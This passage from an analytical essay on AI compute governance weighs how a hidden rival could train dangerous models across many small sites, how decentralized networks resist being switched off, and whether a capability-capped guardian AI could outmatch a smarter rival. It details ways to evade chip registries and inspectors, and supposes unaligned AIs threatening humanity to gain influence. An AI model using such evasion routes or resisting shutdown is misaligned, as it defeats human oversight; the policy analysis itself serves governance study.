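Sites of 5,000 chips would be a bigger problem for a guardian than sites of 16. A state could probably hide many clusters of that size, each drawing about 6 MW, as discussed in the section on hidden data centers. By Epoch AI's rule, eight of them, with 40,000 H100s in total, would do the work of about 27,000 at one site and finish 10^26 FLOP in about 110 days. A guardian that needs 90 days to find and stop a project would have only about 20 days to spare.

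A limit of 16 chips forces the rival to use so many small sites that much of their work cancels out. If the 200,000 chips missing from the registry in an earlier example were split into groups of 16, they would fill 12,500 sites. By the same rule, their yearly output would fall from 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP to about four. Nobody has tested the rule with nearly that many copies, so the real loss could be much larger or smaller.

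### Countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
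| Surprise inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

In the simulation, cutting each site's connection speed from 100 to 10 million bits per second raises the hardware cost of a 10^25-operation training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American download speed is 310 million bits per second, so to impose the lower speed, a government would have to slow everyone's internet to about 3 percent of that average. Monitoring traffic would achieve even less, because most traffic is encrypted and a site would send no more data than an ordinary household connection can carry.

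A chip registry is more promising because a dispersed run needs more chips. Rahman finds that a dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as one at a single site, and most of the extra money goes on chips that the rival must obtain undetected. Location checks would help further, since a large number of chips that stopped responding would be a warning, though most chips already in use cannot respond to such checks. Rahman also suggests chips that exchange data at high speed only with approved neighbors, but this seems unlikely to help much, because low-communication training does not need high speeds between sites.

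More sites also need more people, each of whom might report the project. Suppose two people at each site know what it is for and, as in the earlier whistleblower example, each has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it in a year. With 34 sites, the chance of at least one report in two years is about 24 percent. With 4,706 sites, a report is almost certain. Whistleblowers would probably expose a very large dispersed run, but a run of 10^25 FLOP could easily go unreported. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and in 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

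The treaty measures clusters only by speed. Some chips have far more memory than others of the same speed, so a cluster can stay under the limit while holding a much larger model. Rahman would close this gap by also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. One sentence in his appendix gives 4,000 GB, but the table and the rest of the argument use 1,280. The rule would cut the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. To get an equally good model, the rival would need about five times as many sites, and a 10^25 run would cost roughly 50 percent more. An ordinary eight-chip server has 640 GB, so few honest owners would have to register.

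None of the six measures rates "high" against a state. A guardian AI could improve on some of these ratings by patiently comparing records. If training is spread over 34 sites, each has its own lease, electricity account and server delivery. None of these would stand out alone, but a guardian with access to the records could look for a buyer common to all the sites.

### What finding one site would prove

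Suppose that each of the 34 sites has a 0.5 percent chance of discovery each month. Over two years, the formula for repeated checks gives the chance that at least one comes to light:

1 − 0.995^(34 × 24) ≈ 98 percent

A single site would have only an 11 percent chance of being found within two years. If a project used 34 sites, the guardian would have an even chance of finding at least one within about four months. But a 10^24 FLOP project would need only two sites, and the guardian would have a 21 percent chance of finding at least one of them within two years, so the number of sites helps the guardian only against larger projects.

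The 0.5 percent monthly chance of finding a site is a guess, and may be too high for a site that uses about as much electricity as 22 homes. At 0.1 percent, the chance of finding at least one of the 34 sites falls to 56 percent. The memory limit would help, because five times as many sites would raise that chance back to 98 percent. The formula also treats the sites as independent, but if one team set them all up the same way, a search method that misses one may miss them all.

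Finding one such site might not prove much, because a site of this size would be legal under the draft treaty and a university laboratory could have a similar cluster. Rahman warns that a regulator might be unable to prove that a site belongs to a larger project, though he also thinks that inspecting one could expose the rest. Whether it did would depend on which records inspectors could read. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 useful FLOP in a year, so if a year-old site held a model whose training log recorded 10^24 FLOP, other sites must have contributed. Its network records might show where they were. The treaty would need to treat refusal to open such records as a violation, or inspectors could be left with only a suspicion.

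Seizing one site would not stop the training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google's latest version of the method kept training after whole groups of chips failed, and used them again when they recovered. His team also used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. In a run like the simulated one with 34 sites, each remaining site would have a complete copy of the model, so inspectors should enter as many sites as possible at once. The draft treaty allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in one country, which would not cover all 34.

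A guardian that finds the first site early might therefore do better to watch it and trace the others. This is less risky than it would be with a large cluster because dispersed projects are slow. A two-year run discovered after four months still has 20 months to go.

### Is this a problem yet?

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in March 2025, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can track their chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing. The sites and the construction of fiber-optic cables between them would still be too large to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's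 power problem?* describes an example with 23 data centers that together draw 10 GW and are linked by 4,800 km of fiber.

This is a good argument about the largest companies, but it is much weaker for a rival that needs only 10^25 FLOP and can get it with $31 million of hardware and ordinary internet connections. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread out than the initial training on text. Many machines can generate practice answers separately and send them back. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a company doing this using Apple computers and a model with 8.3 billion weights.

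Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate cases that people often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organization coordinates several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. They see four dangers in these methods:

- More groups could acquire advanced capabilities.
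- A developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting limit.
- Authorities could find it harder to detect training.
- Authorities could find it harder to shut a model down.

Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to matter, because the new methods let developers use scattered chips but do not reduce the number they need. Mueller is the most skeptical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes him as calling AI compute "just distributed computing", and he argues that governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The review suggests that training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. A guardian would then have to rely mainly on the chip registry to notice a project before it finishes.

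### Networks with no off switch

The guardian can arrest or bargain with the owner of a covert project, but a volunteer network may have thousands of owners in many countries. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, points out that a model spread across such a network keeps running as long as enough members stay online to hold all of its parts. Nearly all members would have to disconnect within a short time to stop it. If the network pays its members, they have a reason to stay, and a persuasive model could recruit more.

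Long works for Pluralis, which builds such networks, and he believes they would reduce the risks of AI overall by making training public and spreading control. He still considers the lack of an off switch their most serious long-term risk. He suggests that outsiders might wreck a dangerous run by joining it and submitting bad updates. This would take a lot of computing power, which a guardian with most of the world's chips could supply. But networks already have defenses against bad updates. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator scored the contributions, chose which ones to include, and limited how far any single one could change the model. If such checks became nearly perfect, Long thinks the only remaining option might be to cut communication lines or take other physical action.

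Today's training networks are easier to stop than a fully decentralized one would be. Training Covenant-72B depended on the network's validator and on Cloudflare's storage service, so an order to Cloudflare would at least have interrupted the run. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralized, although some developers wanted theirs to be. But removing the organizers may not be enough to stop a network. When the company behind Covenant-72B left its network in April 2026, volunteers restarted its projects from the published code, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

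An open network is easy to find because it has to advertise for members, and a guardian could join and watch the training from inside. The guardian would have to act before the training ended, because the developers might then publish the weights. Covenant-72B's developers published the finished weights, along with copies saved during training, under a license that lets anyone use them.

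## Methods that need less computing power

A rival with a better training method can do with a few chips what used to take thousands, so it has much less to hide. The limits in the earlier sections, from the 32,000 H100s that a guardian could overlook to the 16 that the draft treaty leaves undeclared, all depend on F, the FLOP needed for a dangerous model. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields, and F falls as it rises. Researchers usually measure a gain in efficiency by the compute it saves. If a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs as well as an older one that took 10^25, the gain is tenfold.

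If the compute needed for the same capability falls g-fold every year, then

F after t years = F today / g^t

The time to build falls by the same factor, and so does the size of the largest cluster that a guardian can safely ignore. Better chips further reduce the electricity needed. If g is 3 and computing power per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a project that needs 32,000 H100s and 48 MW today would need less than half a megawatt in three years, about as much as 400 American homes use.

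### How soon 16 chips would be enough

Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed for a year perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 was that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 2,000 times as much. The time until the 16 chips could match it in a year is

t = ln(2,000) / ln(g)

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Years until 16 H100s match Grok 4 | Cluster the guardian can ignore after two years |
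| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57-fold | 17 | 13,000 |
| 2.1-fold | 10 | 7,300 |
| 3-fold | 6.9 | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 4.2 | 890 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 320 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 | 80 |
| 60-fold | 1.9 | 9 |

The last column starts from 32,000 H100s. At the 40 percent of top speed used in earlier examples, the gap would be 2,500-fold instead of 2,000-fold, and closing it would take about two and a half months longer at the threefold rate.

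Grok 4 is only a stand-in, since nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model would take. If it took ten times as much as Grok 4, the 16 chips would need another 2.1 years at the threefold rate, but less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Knowing g is therefore at least as important to the guardian as knowing F.

### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which draws on test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its errors shrink in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. The researchers could therefore estimate how much bigger an old model and its data would have had to be to predict as well as a newer one. They found that the compute needed for the same performance halved about every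 eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on text, and leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

Anson Ho, one of the study's lead researchers, has since become less sure of its estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives a wider interval from updated data, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. He also cites Parker Whitfill's objection that the method assumes every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, but he would not be surprised by anything from 2-fold to 50-fold.

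The sixfold rate is from a 2025 study by Ho and others that used a combined score on many tests. They used only 12 models from Meta's Llama series to estimate how capability rises with compute. Their other methods gave rates of 10-fold and 20-fold.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, got the sixtyfold rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of a combined benchmark score, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. Compute needs fell about twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold. An average using weights he chose himself was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. He expects a rate of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

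The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such a wide spread showed the method to be unreliable, and that developers increasingly train models to do well on the benchmarks. He also said that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute distorted the results. Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that this answered his point about the two models. Their predictions were also similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match it with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23. Sixteen H100s running at half speed could perform the smaller amount in about 9 months and the larger in about 14.

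Scher measured catch-up, the speed at which others match a level that somebody has already reached. After a halt, a rival might progress more slowly beyond the level where the leaders stopped, because it would have no one to copy. But the catch-up rate would still apply up to that level.

The lowest rates come from researchers who trained old and new models themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The compute needed fell only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data cut it 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. They note that their models were very small and that they tested only a sample of the known improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in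 AI*, estimated a 2.1-fold fall a year from 2012 to 2023, mostly by extrapolating from small experiments.

Several estimates are around three- or fourfold, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: the result from Ho and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate about the price of using models rather than the cost of training them.

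A guardian can't safely plan for the middle of the range. If it assumes that the computing power needed falls 3-fold a year when the true rate is 20-fold, then after two years it will be ignoring clusters up to 44 times larger than the largest it can safely ignore.

### Sudden jumps

Progress also comes in jumps that average rates don't show. The transformer, a model design from 2017, underlies nearly all of today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from Ho's 2024 study that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 60-fold reduction from the same study, and their own experiments suggest a 77-fold reduction for training runs of the size common in 2017. Such estimates depend heavily on the size of the run and the older design used for comparison.

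A guardian could leave a margin for one such discovery. If it can safely ignore clusters of up to 32,000 H100s under known methods, it would have to lower that limit to about 4,400 to allow for a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, or to about 420 for a 77-fold saving. Steady progress shows up in published models, but a rival can keep a breakthrough secret until its training run is over, so the guardian would probably get no warning.

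### The argument from the brain

The human brain is the main reason to think that F could fall very far. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating how much computation would match the brain. Most of his estimates lay between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. He judged that 10^15, which one H100 chip can perform, was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

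If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, a thirty-year-old has used about 10^24 FLOP for everything he has learned or done, since thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. This is also the threshold at which the draft treaty bans training. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about four years to perform that much computation. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP per second, they would need about two weeks to match the thirty-year-old, and if it runs at 10^17, about 400 years.

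Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has argued in posts since 2023 that an AI that learned the way the brain does could run at human speed on a single consumer graphics chip, and that a small team might be able to build one. He expects this to come from a new kind of AI, not from larger language models. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI needs far more data than a person does to learn the same things, which suggests that much better methods exist. They list brain imitation, evolved programs and hand-written rules as approaches that might one day lead to superintelligence. If one of these worked, it would probably need far less compute than current methods, and they concede that their treaty would not hold up against it.

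The brain shows that such software is possible, but not when anyone will write it. Carlsmith warned that it might be very hard to create. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's design, and the 10^24 FLOP figure doesn't include that search. People have worked on evolved programs and hand-written rules for decades without getting anything close to a modern language model. So a guardian would be wrong to assume that a superintelligence on 16 chips is imminent, or that it is impossible within the 200-year term Goertzel had in mind for his Nanny.

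### Whether better methods take large computers to find

The usual reply to Byrnes is that researchers need large experiments to discover good methods. Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, and compared how each improved with compute. Epoch AI reports that the transformer needed about 6 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the transformer's advantage is 352-fold. A long list of smaller improvements, whose benefit hardly changed with scale, together reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold.

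If most gains work like this, a small project benefits less from new methods than a large one does, and may miss the best ideas because they look unremarkable in small tests. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow the discovery of better algorithms.

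This helps a guardian less than it seems to, because the small runs in these experiments were tiny. One H100 at half speed performs 10^16 FLOP in 20 seconds. Sixteen of them perform 2.5 × 10^23 in a year, about twenty times the budget at which Gundlach and colleagues expect the 352-fold saving. A cluster just within the treaty's limit would therefore get nearly all the known gains that depend on scale, and would miss only discoveries that help in still larger runs. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain, since the researchers measured the LSTMs at under 10^17 FLOP and extended the trend about 100,000-fold.

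Other evidence suggests that useful research needs little compute. In a 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett, another author of the treaty, catalogued 36 improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that about half of them would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. However, the compute used for the more compute-intensive improvements roughly doubled each year. I expect a strict limit on chips to slow the search for better methods without coming close to ending it.

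AI could speed up the search for methods that need less computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems do the next round of research. If the loop kept accelerating without new hardware, limits on hardware would no longer prevent very powerful AI. The loop accelerates only if efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Some published estimates are above that threshold and others are below it.

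Ho thinks the estimates contain two errors. They assume software improves threefold a year, which he considers too slow, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. They also credit researchers with savings that came from larger training runs, so correcting that error makes an explosion less likely. On balance he leans toward thinking an explosion won't happen, but he gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year, which would close the 2,000-fold gap in about eight months.

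A shortage of good training data might also hold back an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would slow one but not stop it. Patel and Han mention a related point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in data were of a kind that automated researchers could find just by testing one dataset after another.

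AI research done by AI runs on chips, so a guardian that audits declared data centers could limit the number of chips used for it. The guardian couldn't limit human engineers' thinking this way.

A remaining argument for controlling compute is that better methods also help whoever holds the most of it. If a saving lets a small rival train the previous best model, it also lets the owners of large data centers train something much better. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Heim treats control of compute as a temporary measure for this reason. He expects police and governments to rely afterward on AI systems that are better than those of criminals. He and his interviewer were more frightened than reassured by the prospect of AI systems fighting each other faster than people can follow.

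A guardian AI with capped intelligence cannot fully benefit from methods that need less computing power. It could run more copies of itself on the same chips, but it could not use the freed computing power to become more intelligent.

### Starting from a finished model

A rival that already has a good model can skip most of the training. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. That would take 16 years on 16 H100s running at half speed, but the weights are public and anyone can download them. At one byte each, the 671 billion weights fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so a cluster of that size, which nobody has to declare, can run the model.

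The rival can also improve the model it has downloaded. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most models of the past few years. For a model of R1's size, that would take the 16 chips less than 20 months. Ho's review cites an estimate that a single new post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more pre-training compute would. The developers of a public model will already have used some of these techniques, so a rival can't count on the whole gain.

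Nobody can recall published weights, but a guardian could still limit the number of chips that run them and forbid the release of stronger models. The same applies to stolen weights, except that the original can be guarded, so the guardian would have to enforce good security wherever the most capable models are stored. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before a dangerous model exists, which would leave no such model to steal. If one already existed, they say, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which they expect to be more invasive.

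Even without a large model's weights, a rival can use it as a teacher by training a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, and the guardian can restrict access to the teacher. It could require companies to keep customer records and cut off anyone who collects answers in bulk, but this wouldn't work for teachers whose weights are public. A guardian more capable than any public model would also have to be careful about its own conversations, because a rival could learn from them.

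Models can also become more capable by using more compute on each answer. Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. Ho and a colleague estimated that the early ones gained as much on some tests as a conventional model would from 10 times more pre-training compute. A limit on training FLOP does not cover this gain, because the extra computation happens when somebody uses the model.

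*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used both to train AI systems and to run them, enforced by security features in the chips. Such caps would limit how much computation a rival can use in total, but a rival with one important question may not need much. Scher cites a study in which AI developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that the cost of running the model does matter on the hardest tasks AI can currently do. However, the price of a given level of performance has dropped 5-fold to 10-fold a year, according to research that Scher cites.

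At declared sites, a guardian could allow a data center to run models but keep the connections between its chips too slow for training, which with current methods needs much faster connections than inference does. The low-communication methods that spread training over many sites weaken this control. It also doesn't stop a model from using its permitted running time to do AI research. Scher and colleagues consider this misuse much harder to detect than the training of a new model. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for it to matter much, but warned that monitoring would get harder, or even impossible, the longer governments waited.

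### Banning the research

Since better methods undermine every limit on chips, Scher and colleagues would ban the research that produces them. They call such bans a bad idea in normal circumstances. Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train outside monitored sites or to get around the FLOP limits
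- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Part of the treaty's technical body classifies restricted projects as either controlled or banned research. Governments must monitor and report controlled research, and nobody may fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, stays legal if it does not advance general AI abilities.

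The idea has precedents, with mixed results. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 US export controls treated encryption as a weapon, and the government issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents, yet strong encryption spread around the world. The most encouraging precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

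Each government would have to penalize violations and provide a secure channel for researchers who accidentally discover a banned method. The interviews and embedded auditors described earlier would help check compliance. Inspectors would also examine permitted training runs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest that someone had done banned research.

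Training runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need approval. Sixteen H100s at half speed reach that amount in about two weeks. The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiments used 10^19 FLOP, which takes one H100 less than six hours at the same speed. People could therefore do a lot of research on training efficiency without needing approval. Lowering the threshold to cover this research would bring in thousands of university projects and would still miss people using a good graphics card.

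### Enforcing a ban on ideas one cannot judge

A guardian with a capability cap could compare the code in every declared run with the approved list and refuse whatever did not match, without having to understand why a new method worked. Anyone who wanted to use an unlisted method would first have to prove it harmless.

Outside declared data centers, the guardian would have to judge papers, conversations and private code, and it is hard to separate permitted work from banned work. The transformer's inventors presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, which might have passed under the treaty as research on a specific use. Most of the savings Patel and Han found came from better ways of choosing and filtering text. That work would be even harder to classify, because any search engine company might do it for its own reasons.

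The guardian could test each suspicious method instead of relying on judgment, by training one small model with the method and another without it and measuring the compute saved. A test run of 10^19 FLOP takes one H100 less than six hours at half speed, so the runs for 100,000 methods a year would keep only about 64 chips busy. Even 1,000 follow-up runs at 10^22 FLOP would take only about 630 chips for a year. These tests would probably have caught the transformer, which already needed about 6 times less compute than its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP. They would miss a method that does worse than existing ones in small runs and better in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods may exist. They would also miss any method the guardian hadn't heard of.

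Testing would also create a security risk. A guardian that tried every promising idea would gradually compile the world's best guide to training powerful AI with less computing power. It would have to keep the guide to recognize those methods when someone else used them, and a rival that stole it could skip years of research.

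## A smarter rival against a guardian with more resources

A rival that gets past the controls on chips and research may end up with an AI smarter than the guardian. The rival would probably still have far fewer chips, because large clusters are hard to hide. Neyman's night watchman could respond by improving itself, but a guardian with a capability cap could not. In Goertzel's comparison, the capped guardian would now be in the chimpanzees' position. It would still have the support of governments, sensors in thousands of places and most of the world's chips.

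### Copying the rival's strategy

The best-known argument that resources would decide such a contest rests on an assumption that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It says that for every strategy unaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what people want, could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. Suppose unaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources. Everyone else could divide into 99 groups with the same resources as the AIs, each using the AIs' strategy. By symmetry, each group should gain as much influence as the AIs, so people would keep 99 percent of it on average.

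The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Because Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have a winning strategy. The proof doesn't show what that strategy is, and nobody knows one for large boards. A guardian with more chips than its rival could likewise have a winning strategy available but not know how to find it.

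Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable starting point and discusses several ways it could fail. Four of them bear on a guardian.

| Exception | Why copying fails | Does it apply to a capped guardian? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal intelligence | People can build very smart AIs, but not equally smart ones that they can trust | Yes, because the cap creates the same gap |
| Threats | An AI that doesn't care about human survival can threaten to kill everyone, and people can't credibly do the same | Yes, if its purpose is to protect people |
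| Short-term wants | People spend resources on the present while the AI invests in future influence | Not to the guardian itself, but to the governments that fund it |
| Bad bargains | People give resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea | To governments and companies that supply the guardian |

In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people would use an AI that had learned from an even smarter AI, whose judgments would reflect everything the unaligned AIs knew about which resources are useful. This may answer Dai's objection if people can build that smarter AI safely, but it doesn't help a capped guardian, because the cap rules out the smarter AI.

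Dai also saw a tension between obeying people and competing well, because an AI that goes along with its users' mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a goal regardless of them, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit those mistakes. A guardian that needs human approval before it acts would have the same disadvantage.

Even if the assumption holds, it is not enough to protect the guardian. Keeping 99 percent of influence on average could mean that the rival always ends up with 1 percent of the world, or that it has a 1 percent chance of taking everything. The first outcome would be tolerable, but the second is what the guardian is meant to prevent. If 69 rivals in succession each had a 1 percent chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 50 percent.

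*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that humanity starts with all the power, so it can lose that power only by making a mistake. The same is true of a guardian that starts out controlling nearly all the chips. But against a smarter opponent, the dangerous mistakes are the ones the guardian can't recognize, such as accepting a trade whose harm appears only years later.

### Ninety copies against one

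A guardian that can't become smarter can still run more copies of itself. If it used a seventh of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 90 times as many chips as a rival with a hidden cluster of 32,000. If both AIs needed the same computing power to run, it would also have about 90 times as many copies. A simple formula for what the copies achieve together is

output = q × N^λ

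Here q is the quality of each copy, meaning how much it could achieve alone in a given time, and N is the number of copies. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well the copies combine. If λ were 1, twice as many copies would achieve twice as much. For research it is below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

Economists use the same exponent to describe how research speeds up as the number of researchers grows, but they disagree about its value. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many studies and found an average of about 0.2, along with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research by labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how far AI researchers could speed up technology, uses 0.75. METR's *A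 simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also includes a constant for diminishing returns to additional labor.

The example below assumes λ = 0.4. Some AI forecasters have used this value as their best guess, and others consider it too low. With λ = 0.4, 1,000 researchers would achieve as much as one researcher working 16 times faster. With λ = 0.2, they would achieve only as much as one researcher working four times faster, which is hard to believe.

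| λ | Output of 90 copies compared with one | Copies needed to match one AI of ten times the quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 29 | 22 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 |

At λ = 0.4, the guardian's 90-fold advantage in copies makes up for a rival about six times as good. The result depends only on the ratio, so it's the same for 90 copies against one and for 90 million against a million. The last column comes from solving the formula for N. The guardian needs Q^(1/λ) times as many copies to match a rival whose quality is Q times its own. Against a rival ten times as good, that is anywhere from 22 to 100,000 times as many copies, depending on which value of λ is right.

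A smarter AI usually needs more computing power to run, which would help the guardian. If each copy of the rival needed ten times as many chips, the guardian would have 900 copies for each of the rival's, and its advantage at λ = 0.4 would rise from sixfold to fifteenfold.

But the guardian's advantage may not last, because the rival's AI can improve while the quality of the guardian's stays fixed. Suppose better methods double the quality of the rival's AI every six months on the same chips. The sixfold advantage would disappear in about 16 months. If the guardian's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, the advantage would last about 21 months. The extra chips add only a little time because, at λ = 0.4, multiplying them by 2.5 multiplies output by only 1.4.

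Nobody knows whether a rival could improve that quickly. If the software feedback loop that Forethought describes became self-sustaining, it could produce much better AI within months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many AI tests, has recently made AI research about 9 percent more productive. By their rough calculation, that figure would have to reach 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without extra chips or people. They think the figure has been rising.

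The formula's weakest part is q. Cunningham and colleagues warn that researchers poorly understand the "returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a smarter system can achieve. A rival that scores slightly higher on tests might be only slightly better at evading inspectors, or far better. For some problems, a less intelligent system may have a quality (q) of zero, and then the number of copies doesn't matter.

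### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The values of λ in the table come from research, but much of a guardian's work is easier to divide among copies. A copy watching a building in Peru doesn't duplicate the work of a copy watching one in Poland, so λ is close to 1 and 90 times as many copies can watch about 90 times as many sites. Extra copies add little when the task is recognizing a new kind of attack, because they may all make the same mistake.

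In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) argues that more researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. A factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as much of everything, but a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. His formula sets useful research effort equal to the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools can coordinate. Once the available effort exceeds that amount, extra researchers add nothing until someone improves the tools.

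Unlike human teams, copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when AI takes over research. But the copies also think alike. Trammell suggests that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about quantum mechanics, may have advanced the subject faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

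The same problem could ruin a guardian's defenses. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of noticing something wrong with a new kind of attack. If 500 copies judged independently, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. If all 500 always made the same judgment, the chance would still be 1 percent.

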